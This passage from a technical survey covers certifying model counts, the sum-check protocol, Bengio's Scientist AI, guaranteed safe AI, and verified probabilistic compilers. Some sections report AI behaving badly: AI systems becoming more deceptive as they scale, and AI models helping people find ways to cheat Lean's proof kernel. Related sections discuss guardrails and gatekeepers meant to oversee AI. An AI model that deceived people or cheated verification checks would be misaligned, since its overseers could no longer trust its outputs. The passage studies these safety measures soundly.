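The certificate, called CPOG, shows that the graph and the original formula have the same solutions. The first half adds clauses, each with a list of reasons as in LRAT, to show that every solution of the formula also satisfies the graph. The second half deletes the original clauses one at a time and shows that each follows from what remains, so the graph has no extra solutions. The checker also confirms that the "or" and "and" nodes meet their required conditions.

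The team proved in Lean that if the checker accepts a certificate, the graph is equivalent to the formula and the pass through the graph gives the correct weighted count. Each run then only has to check its own certificate. Users still have to trust Lean's kernel, the compiler that turns the Lean checker into machine code, and Lean's unverified fast arithmetic. They can check the parser by printing the parsed formula and comparing the output with the original file.

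The test set had 180 formulas from the 2022 model counting competitions. D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and the team could fully check 111. For seven others, they could check only that every solution of the graph is also a solution of the formula, which makes the count a certified lower bound. The remaining five were too large for either check.

Generating a certificate and checking it with a fast checker written in C typically took 12.5 times as long as D4 took to compile the formula. The Lean-verified checker was typically about 3.5 times slower than the C one on all but the smallest problems. Some certificates exceeded 150 gigabytes. SAT solvers, by contrast, can produce their proofs with very little overhead.

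In thousands of runs, Bryant and colleagues never caught D4 giving a wrong result. A better argument for taking the extra time is a flaw they found in CD4, an earlier certification system. CD4 borrowed a rule from SAT proofs that allows a new clause as long as it doesn't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. But over three variables, "x1 or x3" has six solutions, and adding the permitted clause "x2 or not x3" leaves four, so the formula is still satisfiable but the count is wrong. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that a dishonest compiler could use this to get a false result past CD4's checkers. They also found a loophole in their own rules, but only when they tried to prove them sound.

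### Certifying an approximate count

Approximate counters can handle larger problems. ApproxMC, introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint takes a random set of variables and requires either an even or an odd number of them to be true, which removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough are left, the program counts them and doubles the result once for every constraint it added. A single estimate can be far off, so the program repeats the process and takes the median.

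The user sets a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With the usual settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate has at least an 80 percent probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents ApproxMCCert, a version of ApproxMC that produces certificates, and a checker for them.

"Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting" proves the probabilistic part once, in Isabelle/HOL. The theorem says that, however buggy or dishonest the counter is, the checker accepts a count outside the tolerance with probability at most δ. Each run then only needs a check that the counter stopped adding constraints at the right point. At the usual settings, a run has nine rounds and the threshold is 73 solutions. If the counter stopped after m constraints in some round, the certificate must contain at least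 73 different solutions that satisfy the first m − 1. It must also list every solution that satisfies all m, and there must be fewer than 73 of these. A separate verified checker uses an unsatisfiability proof to confirm that the list is complete. The number of such proofs depends on δ and doesn't grow with the number of variables.

The random bits come from an external generator, which users have to trust. The counter and the checker receive the same bits, so the counter can't choose constraints that produce a particular answer. It could still bias the result by withholding valid certificates. Rejected runs don't count as errors under the limit of δ, so a counter could stay within that limit while supplying valid certificates only when its estimate is bad. Anyone who reran it with new bits until the checker accepted would then get a wrong count.

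Of 1,896 test problems, ApproxMC solved 1,211 and ApproxMCCert solved 1,202, at almost the same speed. With the same limits on time and memory, the checker confirmed 1,018 of the 1,202, or 84.7 percent, and took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average. Most of its failures were due to lack of memory. The best uncertified methods solve 1,787 of the same problems by using preprocessing and a newer counting algorithm, neither of which the checker supports.

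The work also revealed errors that nobody had reported. The underlying SAT solver had a bug that its usual random tests could not find, ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and the published analysis had left out a condition on ε.

A factor of 1.8 matters when the counts are used to compare theories. If each of two marginal likelihoods can be off by that much, their ratio can be off by a factor of 3.24. That is enough to reverse the 2.07 to 1 ratio in favour of the unknown bias after eight heads in ten tosses, but the 93 to 1 ratio after ten heads would still be at least 28 to 1. Reducing the factor to 1.1 would raise the threshold from 73 solutions to about 1,300, and the checker has to go through all of them.

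ApproxMC is a Monte Carlo algorithm, so it makes random choices and has some probability of giving a wrong answer. According to Tan and colleagues, the 2011 survey *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer, argues that randomized algorithms are hard to certify deterministically. If a deterministic checker could recognise every correct answer, one could rerun the algorithm until the checker accepted and never get a wrong answer, which is more than anyone knows how to achieve for many of these problems. ApproxMCCert is consistent with this because its checker confirms only that the counter followed the procedure on the given random bits, and an unlucky set of bits can still lead to a certified count that is badly wrong.

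### The sum-check protocol

The checker, too, can use randomness. In the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, a prover convinces a verifier that an exact count is correct by answering a series of random challenges.

The two programs first turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. For "x1 or x2", the polynomial is g = x1 + x2 − x1x2. They calculate modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, so 8 becomes 1 and −7 becomes 0. The prover claims that the values of g over all four assignments add up to 3.

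The prover begins by leaving the first variable open and summing over the second, which gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at 0 and 1, adds the results and compares the total with the claim. It then picks a random number from 0 to 6 as its challenge, and the polynomial's value at that number becomes the new claim. If the challenge is 5, the prover's next polynomial is g(5, Y) = 5 − 4Y.

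| Claim | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Challenge | New claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 − 4Y | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 | 5 − 12 = −7 = 0 |

No variables are left, so the verifier calculates g(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 = 0 for itself. This matches the last claim, so the verifier accepts the count.

A prover that claims 4 has to start with a polynomial other than X + 1, because X + 1 gives a total of 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so they differ at a random challenge with a probability of at least 6/7. If they agree there, the verifier will accept the false claim. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 5 could send 4X, which passes the first check (0 + 4 = 4) and agrees with X + 1 at 5 (20 = 6 modulo 7), and then answer honestly in the remaining rounds. The verifier therefore has to keep each challenge secret until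 the prover has sent its polynomial for that round, and a record of the exchange proves nothing to a third party who doesn't trust the verifier.

A false claim passes both rounds with probability at most 2/7. Real applications use a prime much larger than 7. For 100 variables, it should exceed 2^100, about 10^30, so that two different counts can't leave the same remainder. If no variable has an exponent above 10 in the polynomial, the probability of error is then at most 100 × 10/10^30, or 10^−27. Bryant and colleagues describe a simpler test based on the same idea. It gives each variable a random weight and compares the weighted counts of two compiled formulas, which will probably differ if the formulas are not equivalent.

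The verifier checks 100 short polynomials and evaluates g at a single point, which takes about as long as reading the formula. It doesn't have to go through all 2^100 assignments, and it needs no terabyte trace or list of solutions. Weights only add one factor per variable to the polynomial, so the verifier can check a marginal likelihood in the same way.

The protocol doesn't reduce the prover's work. To send its first polynomial, the prover has to sum over every assignment of the other 99 variables, and for a formula without helpful structure, no known method is much faster than going through them all. It must do similar sums in every later round, with numbers such as 5 in place of true and false. The protocol is useful when the prover can compute the exact count and the verifier can't. If a theory has too many latent variables for anyone to compute its score exactly, there is no exact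 claim to check.

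## Scientist AI: readable theories scored by a neural network

The sum-check protocol only helps if somebody can compute the exact score, but Scientist AI is designed for theories too large to score exactly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer alternative to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Scientist AI would only explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. People could read its theories, but a neural network would estimate how well each one explains the data.

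### A world model and an inference machine

The design has two parts, both neural networks. One, the world model, is trained to generate each theory with a probability proportional to the theory's prior times its likelihood, which means sampling from the posterior. The prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory in a chosen language. If the prior halves with each bit, then to match the posterior probability of a rival ten bits shorter, a theory must make the data 1,024 times as likely as the rival does.

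The inference machine answers questions. In principle, the right answer is the average of all the theories' answers, weighted by the posterior. There are too many theories to go through, and even one theory can be too much. Take a theory of a garden:

```
rain      = true with probability 0.3
sprinkler = true with probability 0.2
wet_grass = rain or sprinkler
```

A reader can see from this program that rain makes the grass wet. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example to show that it is harder to work out how probable it is that it rained, given that the grass is wet. In this program, the grass is wet with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the probability that it rained is 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. A realistic theory would include snow, leaking pipes and thousands of other causes, and the calculation would have to sum over all their combinations.

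Amortized inference means training a neural network once so that it can give approximate answers to many later questions. A thousand runs of the garden program produce about 440 wet lawns, 300 of them with rain. A network trained on these cases, with a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, learns to give 0.68 as the probability of rain when the lawn is wet. With thousands of causes, training can cover only a tiny part of the combinations, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest from patterns in its training cases.

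The world model's training target is the prior times the likelihood, so it also needs a likelihood for each theory. For a theory with latent variables, this is the marginal likelihood, and the sum is again intractable. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in practice the inference machine could estimate it. The two networks would then depend on each other, because the inference machine would learn from cases the world model generates, and the world model would use the inference machine's estimates to learn which theories are good.

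### What a reader can check

Someone who gets a theory from this system can read its assumptions and notice a missing cause. They can use a short program to count the theory's bits and recompute its prior. If they assign a value to every latent variable, say no rain and the sprinkler on, they can also compute the probability of that one case, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. But they can't check the sum over all the cases, and the ranking of the theories depends on that sum.

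Small errors in the network's probabilities can compound. Suppose the network computes the likelihood of 10,000 observations by multiplying the probability of each one given the earlier ones. If every factor is 0.1 percent too high, the product is too high by a factor of about 22,000, enough to outweigh a 14-bit difference in the prior.

Bengio and colleagues expect the network's errors to be biased, so they would not mostly cancel out as random errors would. Theories that require a lot of computation are often very detailed and give high probability to only a few configurations of the data. A network with limited computing power will tend to miss those configurations and underestimate the likelihood. Their example is quantum physics. Its equations apply to large molecules, but nobody can solve them at that size, so the AI would give more weight to chemical approximations and, for still larger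 systems, to the concepts of biology.

This is a sensible way to choose a theory to work with, and human scientists do much the same. But the score then partly measures the network's limits. A low score may mean that the theory explains the data badly or that the network could not derive the theory's predictions, and a reader cannot tell which.

Bengio and colleagues propose putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities and acting more cautiously when the intervals are wide. Machine learning methods would also produce these intervals, so a sceptic would need a reason to trust the intervals too. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the most precise answers will generally remain uninterpretable, like a physicist's quick intuition about how water will flow.

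### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave the design a more mathematical form. A theory is now a causal model written as a program. For each variable, the program lists the direct causes and some independent random noise, and gives a function that computes the variable's value from them. The garden program is a simple example. Most of the variables are true-or-false statements in natural language, mathematics or code.

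A network called the Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. Its training data separate facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something a particular person said, and whether it is true is a latent variable. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is developing the design, explains that this separation should stop the Predictor from imitating human writers, including their goals and their flattery.

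A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that may bear on a question. For the question about rain and wet grass, it might propose "the sprinkler was on". The Predictor gives that statement a probability, and the system draws true or false accordingly. It then gets the Predictor's probability of rain in each case and averages the results over many draws:

| | Sprinkler on, given wet grass | Rain if it was on | Rain if it was off | Average |
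| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct probabilities | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Sprinkler underrated | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.93 |

The user sees the same reasonable explanation in both rows. The second answer is wrong because the Predictor misjudged the explanation, and no other component judges it. The arrangement resembles a proof search with a kernel, except that a large trained network replaces the kernel's few hundred or few thousand lines of code. De Bruijn's comparison with a narrator who vouches for his own story applies fairly well here. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network fills the kernel's role, and describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth".

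Their partial answer is to penalise the Predictor in training when its probabilities for related statements are inconsistent, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should raise the penalty. Outsiders could also run consistency tests. But a set of answers can be consistent and wrong. Suppose the Predictor gives wet grass a probability of 1/3, rain given wet grass 0.9, and wet grass given no rain 1/21. These numbers are consistent with one another and with the 0.3 chance of rain, but all three are wrong. In the garden example, a checker can easily catch the 1/21, because the program makes the grass wet on one rainless day in five. In a theory with thousands of causes, the probability of wet grass given no rain is an intractable sum, so a checker has nothing to compare the answer with.

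### Convergence as an assumption

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with a single best solution, the exact posterior. They assume that as training continues, the share of questions on which the Predictor differs from the exact posterior by more than some shrinking margin goes to zero.

Bengio and colleagues prove from this assumption that confident mistakes become rare, such as an answer above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9. The proof is short because any such mistake is an error of more than 0.05, and the assumption already makes errors of that size rare. The proof doesn't establish how much computation a given accuracy takes, and they leave measuring the error to future work. Their advice to add a safety margin depends on that measurement. Once someone has established that the Predictor is always within 0.02 of the posterior, for example, a user can treat an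 answer of 0.05 as "at most 0.07".

This kind of accuracy is also poorly suited to scoring theories, because the margin is an absolute difference and likelihoods are tiny. After eight heads in ten tosses, the fair-coin theory scores 1/1024 and the unknown-bias theory 1/495, a difference of only about 0.001. A Predictor that is off by 0.001 on each could rank them in the wrong order. For a hundred tosses of a fair coin, the likelihood is about 10^−30. Asking for the posterior probability of each theory instead avoids the tiny numbers, but the answer doesn't include the score it is based on.

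The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger. It bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor whose errors happen to combine in a way that lets some serious harm past the safety checks. The bound multiplies the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts by the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small, but concede that neither factor can be computed directly. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and a wrong score for a theory would usually be such a mistake.

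### Why use a network at all?

The best argument for accepting a scorer that nobody can audit is that stating a theory is often much easier than working out its consequences. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 proposal that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, while playing Go well takes a large neural network. The laws of physics are also short, but computing exact predictions from them is infeasible for most molecules. A system limited to theories with exactly computable consequences would have to exclude much of science.

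Markov chain Monte Carlo, another approximate method, explores possible explanations by making a long series of random changes. It can be very slow, and it can stay near one good explanation without ever reaching another. A neural network does most of its computation during training, so it can answer a new question quickly. Speed matters because Bengio and colleagues want to use the system as a guardrail that assesses each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out.

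The network can also take questions in ordinary language. An explicit probabilistic program could do the scoring instead, and people could inspect every step, but it would cover only what somebody had written into it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor need not lose any of a language model's expressive power. For any text, one can state that a given word comes next, and the Predictor's probabilities for such statements amount to a language model's predictions. They have not tested whether current training methods achieve this.

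Finally, the network should improve with more computation. The world model can generate as many practice cases as the available computation allows, so a shortage of real data does not limit the inference machine. Because the objective has only one best solution, further training should bring the network's answers closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current AI systems, which in some experiments became more deceptive as they grew. Certificates for exact counts, by comparison, can become too large to check.

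These are good reasons to build such a network, but its mistakes are harder to detect than those of a Go network. The page of rules that defines Go also determines who won, so a bad network visibly loses games. No equally simple test shows that a network has scored a theory badly. People can compare its forecasts with events, for instance by checking whether it rains on about 5 percent of the days to which it gave a 0.05 probability of rain. But this only tests forecasts of things people can observe, and a network could do well on it while misjudging the marginal likelihood of a particular theory.

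There is also little evidence that the method works at scale. As of the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried it only on specialised theories that were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. The 2026 paper lists approximating the posterior efficiently, with calibrated uncertainty, as an open problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, sets a stricter standard. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows an AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The bound must be sound, meaning that the true probability under the model can't exceed it.

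Scientist AI has a component for each of these roles, but its verifier is the Predictor. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55 percent. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds it. If the Predictor had wrongly estimated the chance of harm at a tiny fraction of a percent, the system might well have released the answer. A verifier that met Dalrymple's standard would have to prove that the risk was below the threshold, and the system would withhold any answer that lacked such a proof.

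Such a proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and his co-authors ask only for a model detailed enough for the intended use. That may be realistic for the controls of a power grid, but nobody has a good enough model of how a chatbot affects a lonely user for the proof to be worth much.

Specifications may be even harder. Bengio and colleagues remark of their own guardrail that a definition of harm robust to heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They prefer to state the harm in natural language and let the Predictor weigh several interpretations. The 2024 definition also allows a distribution over specifications, but someone still has to write them formally.

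ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has been trying to put this approach into practice since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched, originally had two aims. One was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

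The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to fund specialised machine learning research because he expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills. He is now a technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports in her updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million meant for training AI models went to tools for formal modelling and proof instead. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

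Ammann wants to keep de Bruijn's division of labour, with AI searching for certificates and a small trusted checker confirming them. One of her examples is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, like a height. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable. Finding such a function can be very hard, and researchers now train neural networks to do it, but checking one is much easier.

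She expects that, as the proofs grow, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. This fits experience with Lean, where every kernel accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. Dalrymple had also hoped that a trusted kernel would be much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests. It probably is, but within a year AI models had helped people find several ways to cheat Lean's kernel.

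### Proving that the network ran

Cryptography can supply a different kind of certificate for a network's score. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certificates for the actions of AI agents. An agent approving an invoice, for example, would have to attach a proof that the approval follows company policy. The method turns a logical condition into a polynomial that equals zero when the condition holds and is positive otherwise. The condition "a = b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. This works because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are, and a product is zero when any factor is.

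A table can record a whole computation in this form. To show that 2² = 4, Gabbay uses three columns, for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. Each of the last two points to the column it builds on. The polynomial condition requires every column to be either the starting case or a correct step from the column it points to. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails, even though the equation is true, because the earlier steps are missing. A cryptographic proof system then produces a short proof that some table meets the condition. The recipient can check this proof without repeating the computation and, if necessary, without seeing the table.

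A neural network's output also comes from a long series of simple arithmetic steps, so a similar certificate could in principle show that a network with weights fixed in advance returned a particular score for a given theory and data set. Producing the proof generally takes much more computation than running the network, but the proof would be useful when the two sides don't trust each other's machines. A company could keep its weights private, but it could not secretly switch to a cheaper network or change an unfavorable score.

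The certificate would prove only that the network returned a given score, not that the score is correct. If the network scores the unknown-bias theory of the coin at 1/300 when the correct value is 1/495, the certificate is still valid. Gabbay similarly warns that, in his own proposal, a certificate shows that a formal condition holds, not that it was the right condition. Here the right condition would be that the score equals the marginal likelihood, or comes within a stated distance of it. To prove that, the prover would have to compute or bound the sum that the network was meant to avoid.

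## Compilers proved to turn a probabilistic program into the right density

Computing or bounding the sum behind a score requires the right formula. In the unknown-bias coin example, readers had to trust that a three-line program stood for the integral of t^8(1 − t)^2. Proof assistants are well suited to checking this step, and some small languages have compilers with a machine-checked proof that they translate programs into formulas correctly.

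### Programs as measures

A measure gives every set of outcomes a non-negative size, and a probability distribution is a measure with total size 1. The measure defined by a program that conditions on data usually has a different total. If the coin program ends by returning t, the measure of any set of values of t is the integral of t^8(1 − t)^2 over that set. The whole range from 0 to 1 has measure 1/495, which is the marginal likelihood, and the range below 0.5 has measure about 0.000066. Dividing the second by the first gives the posterior probability that the coin leans towards tails, about 3.3 percent.

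The measure of a longer program comes from its parts. A line that uses a value drawn by an earlier line has a kernel as its meaning, which is a measure that depends on an input. Averaging the kernel over the values the earlier line can draw combines the two lines. An observation multiplies the weight of the run by a factor, as in the coin program, but for continuous data that factor is a density.

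Most of these languages also let a program multiply its weight by any non-negative number. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) distinguish this "scoring" from observing. A program that scores may not correspond to any joint distribution over data and parameters. If it doesn't, its total weight is not a marginal likelihood, even if the compiler handles it correctly.

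Scoring can also make the total weight infinite. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin until the first head, which takes n tosses with probability 1/2^n, and then multiplies its weight by 2^n. Each of the infinitely many possible values of n then has weight 1. *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018) credits Sam Staton with the argument that a language with such weights, and with distributions over whole or real numbers, cannot avoid infinite measures.

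Some infinite measures break rules that a compiler relies on, such as the freedom to swap two lines that don't depend on each other. For example, let x and y be numbers between 0 and 1, with sets of x measured by their length and sets of y by how many points they contain. The size of the set of pairs with x = y then depends on the order of summation. Each x has exactly one matching y, so summing over y first and then over x gives 1. Each y has one matching x, a single point of length zero, so summing over x first gives 0.

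Staton addressed this problem with s-finite measures, which are sums of countably many finite measures. The weights on the whole numbers qualify, but counting the points of an interval doesn't, because no list can contain them all. *The Geometry of Bayesian Programming* (2019) describes s-finite kernels as a particularly nice way to make sampling and scoring steps interchangeable. Staton also argued that first-order programs, which draw numbers and other plain data, correspond exactly to s-finite measures and kernels, so the restriction excludes none of them.

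A higher-order program can also draw functions. A theory of crop growth, for example, might draw a whole growth curve and pass it to other parts of the program. Ordinary measure theory can't handle this in general. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that one cannot choose the measurable sets of functions so that applying a function to a number is always measurable. Quasi-Borel spaces, which Heunen, Kammar, Staton and Yang introduced in 2017, avoid the problem by specifying which ways of generating a random element are permitted, rather than which sets are measurable. A random curve is then a rule that takes a random seed and a time and returns a height, and the rule only has to be measurable in the seed and the time together.

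### Deriving a density step by step

A measure gives sizes to sets, but scoring a theory on exact real-valued data takes a density. Scientists often wrote the density by hand, next to a separate program that simulated the data, and had to keep the two consistent. Bhat, Borgström and colleagues (2017), in *Deriving Probability Density Functions from Probabilistic Functional Programs*, present a compiler that derives the density from the simulation. Their language, Fun, has no recursion. One of their examples, with the names changed, is:

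```
t = draw from Uniform(0, 1)
b = draw from Coin(t)              # heads has probability t
return t + 1 if b is heads, otherwise t
```

The compiler works through the program while building up a joint density for everything drawn so far.

1. The first draw contributes the density of the uniform distribution, which is 1 between 0 and 1.
2. Binding b to a second draw multiplies the joint density by t for heads and by 1 − t for tails.
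3. The conditional splits the calculation in two. The heads branch keeps the factor t, and the tails branch keeps 1 − t.
4. The heads branch returns z = t + 1. The compiler solves this for t and substitutes z − 1, which gives the density z − 1 for z between 1 and 2. The tails branch returns t unchanged, so its density is 1 − z for z between 0 and 1.
5. The density of the whole program is the sum of the two branches.

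Each branch has an area of 1/2, so the total is 1, as it should be. Step 4 is a change of variable. Adding a constant only shifts the density, but most operations also stretch or squeeze it. If x has density f, the compiler uses these rules:

| Program returns | Density at z |
| --- | --- |
| x + 3 | f(z − 3) |
| 2x | f(z/2)/2 |
| 1/x | f(1/z)/z² |
| e^x | f(log z)/z for positive z, otherwise 0 |

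Doubling x spreads the same probability over twice the length, which is why the second rule divides by 2.

If a program draws variables that it doesn't return (the latent variables, in a scientific theory), the compiler puts an integral over them into the formula. Evaluating that integral is a separate and usually harder problem.

Bhat and colleagues tried the compiler on three textbook models and three from ecology and climate science. The largest, a model of the global carbon cycle, shrank from 1,532 lines to 402. On the five models where they could compare speeds, inference with compiled densities took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long as with handwritten ones.

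### What the compiler proves and what it rejects

According to the soundness theorem, if the compiler accepts a program and returns a function, then for any measurable set, the probability that the program's result falls in the set equals the integral of the function over it. The program must be well typed and have no undefined variables. The theorem gives no guarantee that the compiler will accept a program, and some programs have no density to find:

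```
x = draw from Normal(0, 1)
return max(0, x)
```

Half of the program's runs return exactly 0. A density would have to integrate to 1/2 over that single point, but the integral of any function over a single point is zero. When the program is written in Fun as a conditional, one branch returns the real constant 0, and the compiler has no rule for real constants because they have no density.

Such programs are common. A rain gauge reads exactly zero on every dry day, so a theory of rainfall needs something like the `max`. Scoring zeros by their probability and other readings by their density is risky when a rival theory is purely continuous. Suppose the only reading is 0. The theory above gives it probability 0.5. A theory that returns x itself has a density at 0 of 0.4 per millimetre, or 4 per centimetre, so changing the unit would reverse the ranking.

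The compiler also rejects some programs that do have densities. By its rules, it accepts 2x but not x + x. To add two random quantities it needs their joint density, and the pair (x, x) has none because all its probability lies on a line. It also rejects a program that defines a variable without a density, even if the program never uses that variable. A user can often rewrite a rejected program so that the compiler accepts it, but a theory from an AI system would then need a second check that the rewritten version means the same thing.

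Bhat and colleagues proved their theorem on paper. In *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions*, Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow (2017) used Isabelle to build a compiler for a slightly smaller language and prove it sound. The project took about three months and 10,000 lines, roughly a third of them general measure theory and auxiliary lemmas. The compiler has had an entry in Isabelle's public archive since October 2014.

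The proof has two stages. An abstract compiler first translates programs into mathematical functions inside Isabelle's logic, where integrals are easier to reason about. A concrete compiler then produces formulas that a computer can print, and a second proof shows that these formulas represent the same functions. Much of the work went into side conditions, such as showing that every function is measurable, which the pen-and-paper proof mostly omitted.

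On the example with t and b, the verified compiler returned a very long formula that simplifies to the same answer. The compiler doesn't simplify it, so whoever does must also be trusted. The language also replaces undefined results, such as the logarithm of a negative number or an integral that doesn't exist, with 0. As with 2/0 in Lean, a mistake in a theory can therefore produce a well-defined theory that nobody intended.

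### A verified compiler for part of Stan

Stan is one of the most widely used probabilistic languages, but for years it had no formal definition. *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (Gorinova, Gordon and Sutton, 2018) formally defined a core part of the language. A line such as `t ~ uniform(0, 1)` adds the logarithm of a density to a running total called `target`, although it looks like a random draw.

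In *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, Tassarotti and Tristan (2023) built ProbCompCert, a compiler for a subset of Stan. It translates programs to C and passes the result to CompCert, an existing verified C compiler. They used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) to verify the three compilation steps that depend on the distribution a program represents.

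The first step replaces each `~` line with an explicit addition to `target`.

The second removes limits on parameters. Stan's sampler explores the possible values of t by random moves, and it works better when no move can leave the permitted range. The compiler therefore replaces t with a parameter u that can take any real value, where t = 1/(1 + e^−u). This is a change of variable, so the density needs an extra factor of t(1 − t). If a buggy compiler left this factor out, the results would be wrong, but not obviously so. After eight heads in ten tosses, the posterior average of t would be 0.8 instead of 0.75, and the marginal likelihood would be 1/72 instead of 1/495.

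The third step drops constants. The sampler only compares the densities of different parameter values, so adding the same constant to every value of `target` doesn't affect it. ProbCompCert's correctness theorem covers the posterior, where such constants cancel, but they don't cancel in the marginal likelihood. The normal density contains the factor 1/√(2π), and dropping it for each of 100 measurements would multiply the marginal likelihood by about 10^40. A compiler proved correct for estimating a theory's parameters can therefore still give wrong results when used to compare theories. To score theories, one would have to switch this step off or keep track of every constant it removed.

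While verifying one of the steps, Tassarotti and Tristan found an error in Stan's reference manual. The manual treated the optimised version of `~` as equivalent to a particular addition to `target`, but this holds only under certain conditions, which ProbCompCert now checks. The compiler doesn't support vectorised operations or nested arrays. They did not verify the sampler itself, which uses a simple random walk that is much less efficient than Stan's standard method.

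### Newer libraries and verified samplers

The measure theory libraries behind such proofs have grown a lot. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) lists Rocq proofs of the Fubini–Tonelli theorem, on swapping the order of integration, and the Radon–Nikodým theorem, on when one measure has a density with respect to another. Hirata and colleagues have built an extensive Isabelle library of quasi-Borel spaces, so proofs can now handle higher-order programs that use continuous distributions. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes a general theory of kernels for Lean, including s-finite ones, and notes that the Isabelle and Rocq versions were influenced more by probabilistic programming. A verified compiler still requires defining a language on top of these libraries and proving each compilation rule correct.

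Another approach is to verify a sampler, a program that produces random results with the right frequencies and doesn't need a density. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee (PLDI 2023) presented verified samplers for programs with loops and conditioning. Their method covers discrete distributions and builds every choice from fair coin flips. To choose "yes" with probability exactly 1/3, without storing 1/3 as a rounded decimal, a program can toss two coins, answer "yes" on two heads and "no" on one head, and start again on two tails.

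Conditioning can work the same way, by throwing away runs that disagree with the data. The fraction of remaining runs estimates the marginal likelihood. But under the fair-coin theory, only about one run in 10^30 reproduces a given sequence of a hundred tosses, so verified sampling of this kind is a poor way to score a theory on a lot of data.

### Errors in unverified systems

Ordinary inference software has plenty of bugs. In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) used a fuzzing tool, which automatically generated large numbers of probabilistic programs with matching data and checked for crashes and inaccurate answers. It found 67 previously unknown bugs in Edward, Pyro and Stan. Developers had already accepted 51 of the team's fixes, some of them to the numerical libraries those systems rely on.

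Bugs that only bias the answer are the hardest to notice. Tassarotti and Tristan describe one in Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 that slightly biased the estimates of almost every program and went unnoticed for more than six months. Users rarely know the true posterior, and a sampler is only guaranteed to approach it in the long run, so a wrong answer can look like one that needs more running time.

Sometimes the software works as designed but the user has asked it for something undefined. In variational inference, the user supplies a second program, the guide, and the system adjusts the guide until its distribution is close to the posterior. Suppose a theory draws a noise level between 0 and 10, and the guide draws it from a normal distribution. The guide will sometimes produce a negative noise level, which has zero probability under the theory. The system then has to take the logarithm of zero,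 which makes the quantity it is optimising infinite or undefined. *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents an automatic check for this kind of mismatch and applies it to a small sample, eight examples from Pyro's website that new users learn from. Six passed, one had a bug, and one used the inference engine in a non-standard way.

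### Real numbers on a machine without them

The verified compilers remove one source of error, the translation from program to density. Users must still trust the proof assistant's kernel, whatever turns the verified compiler into machine code, and the routines that evaluate any integrals left in the formula. The largest gap is between real numbers and floating-point numbers, the rounded values that computers calculate with.

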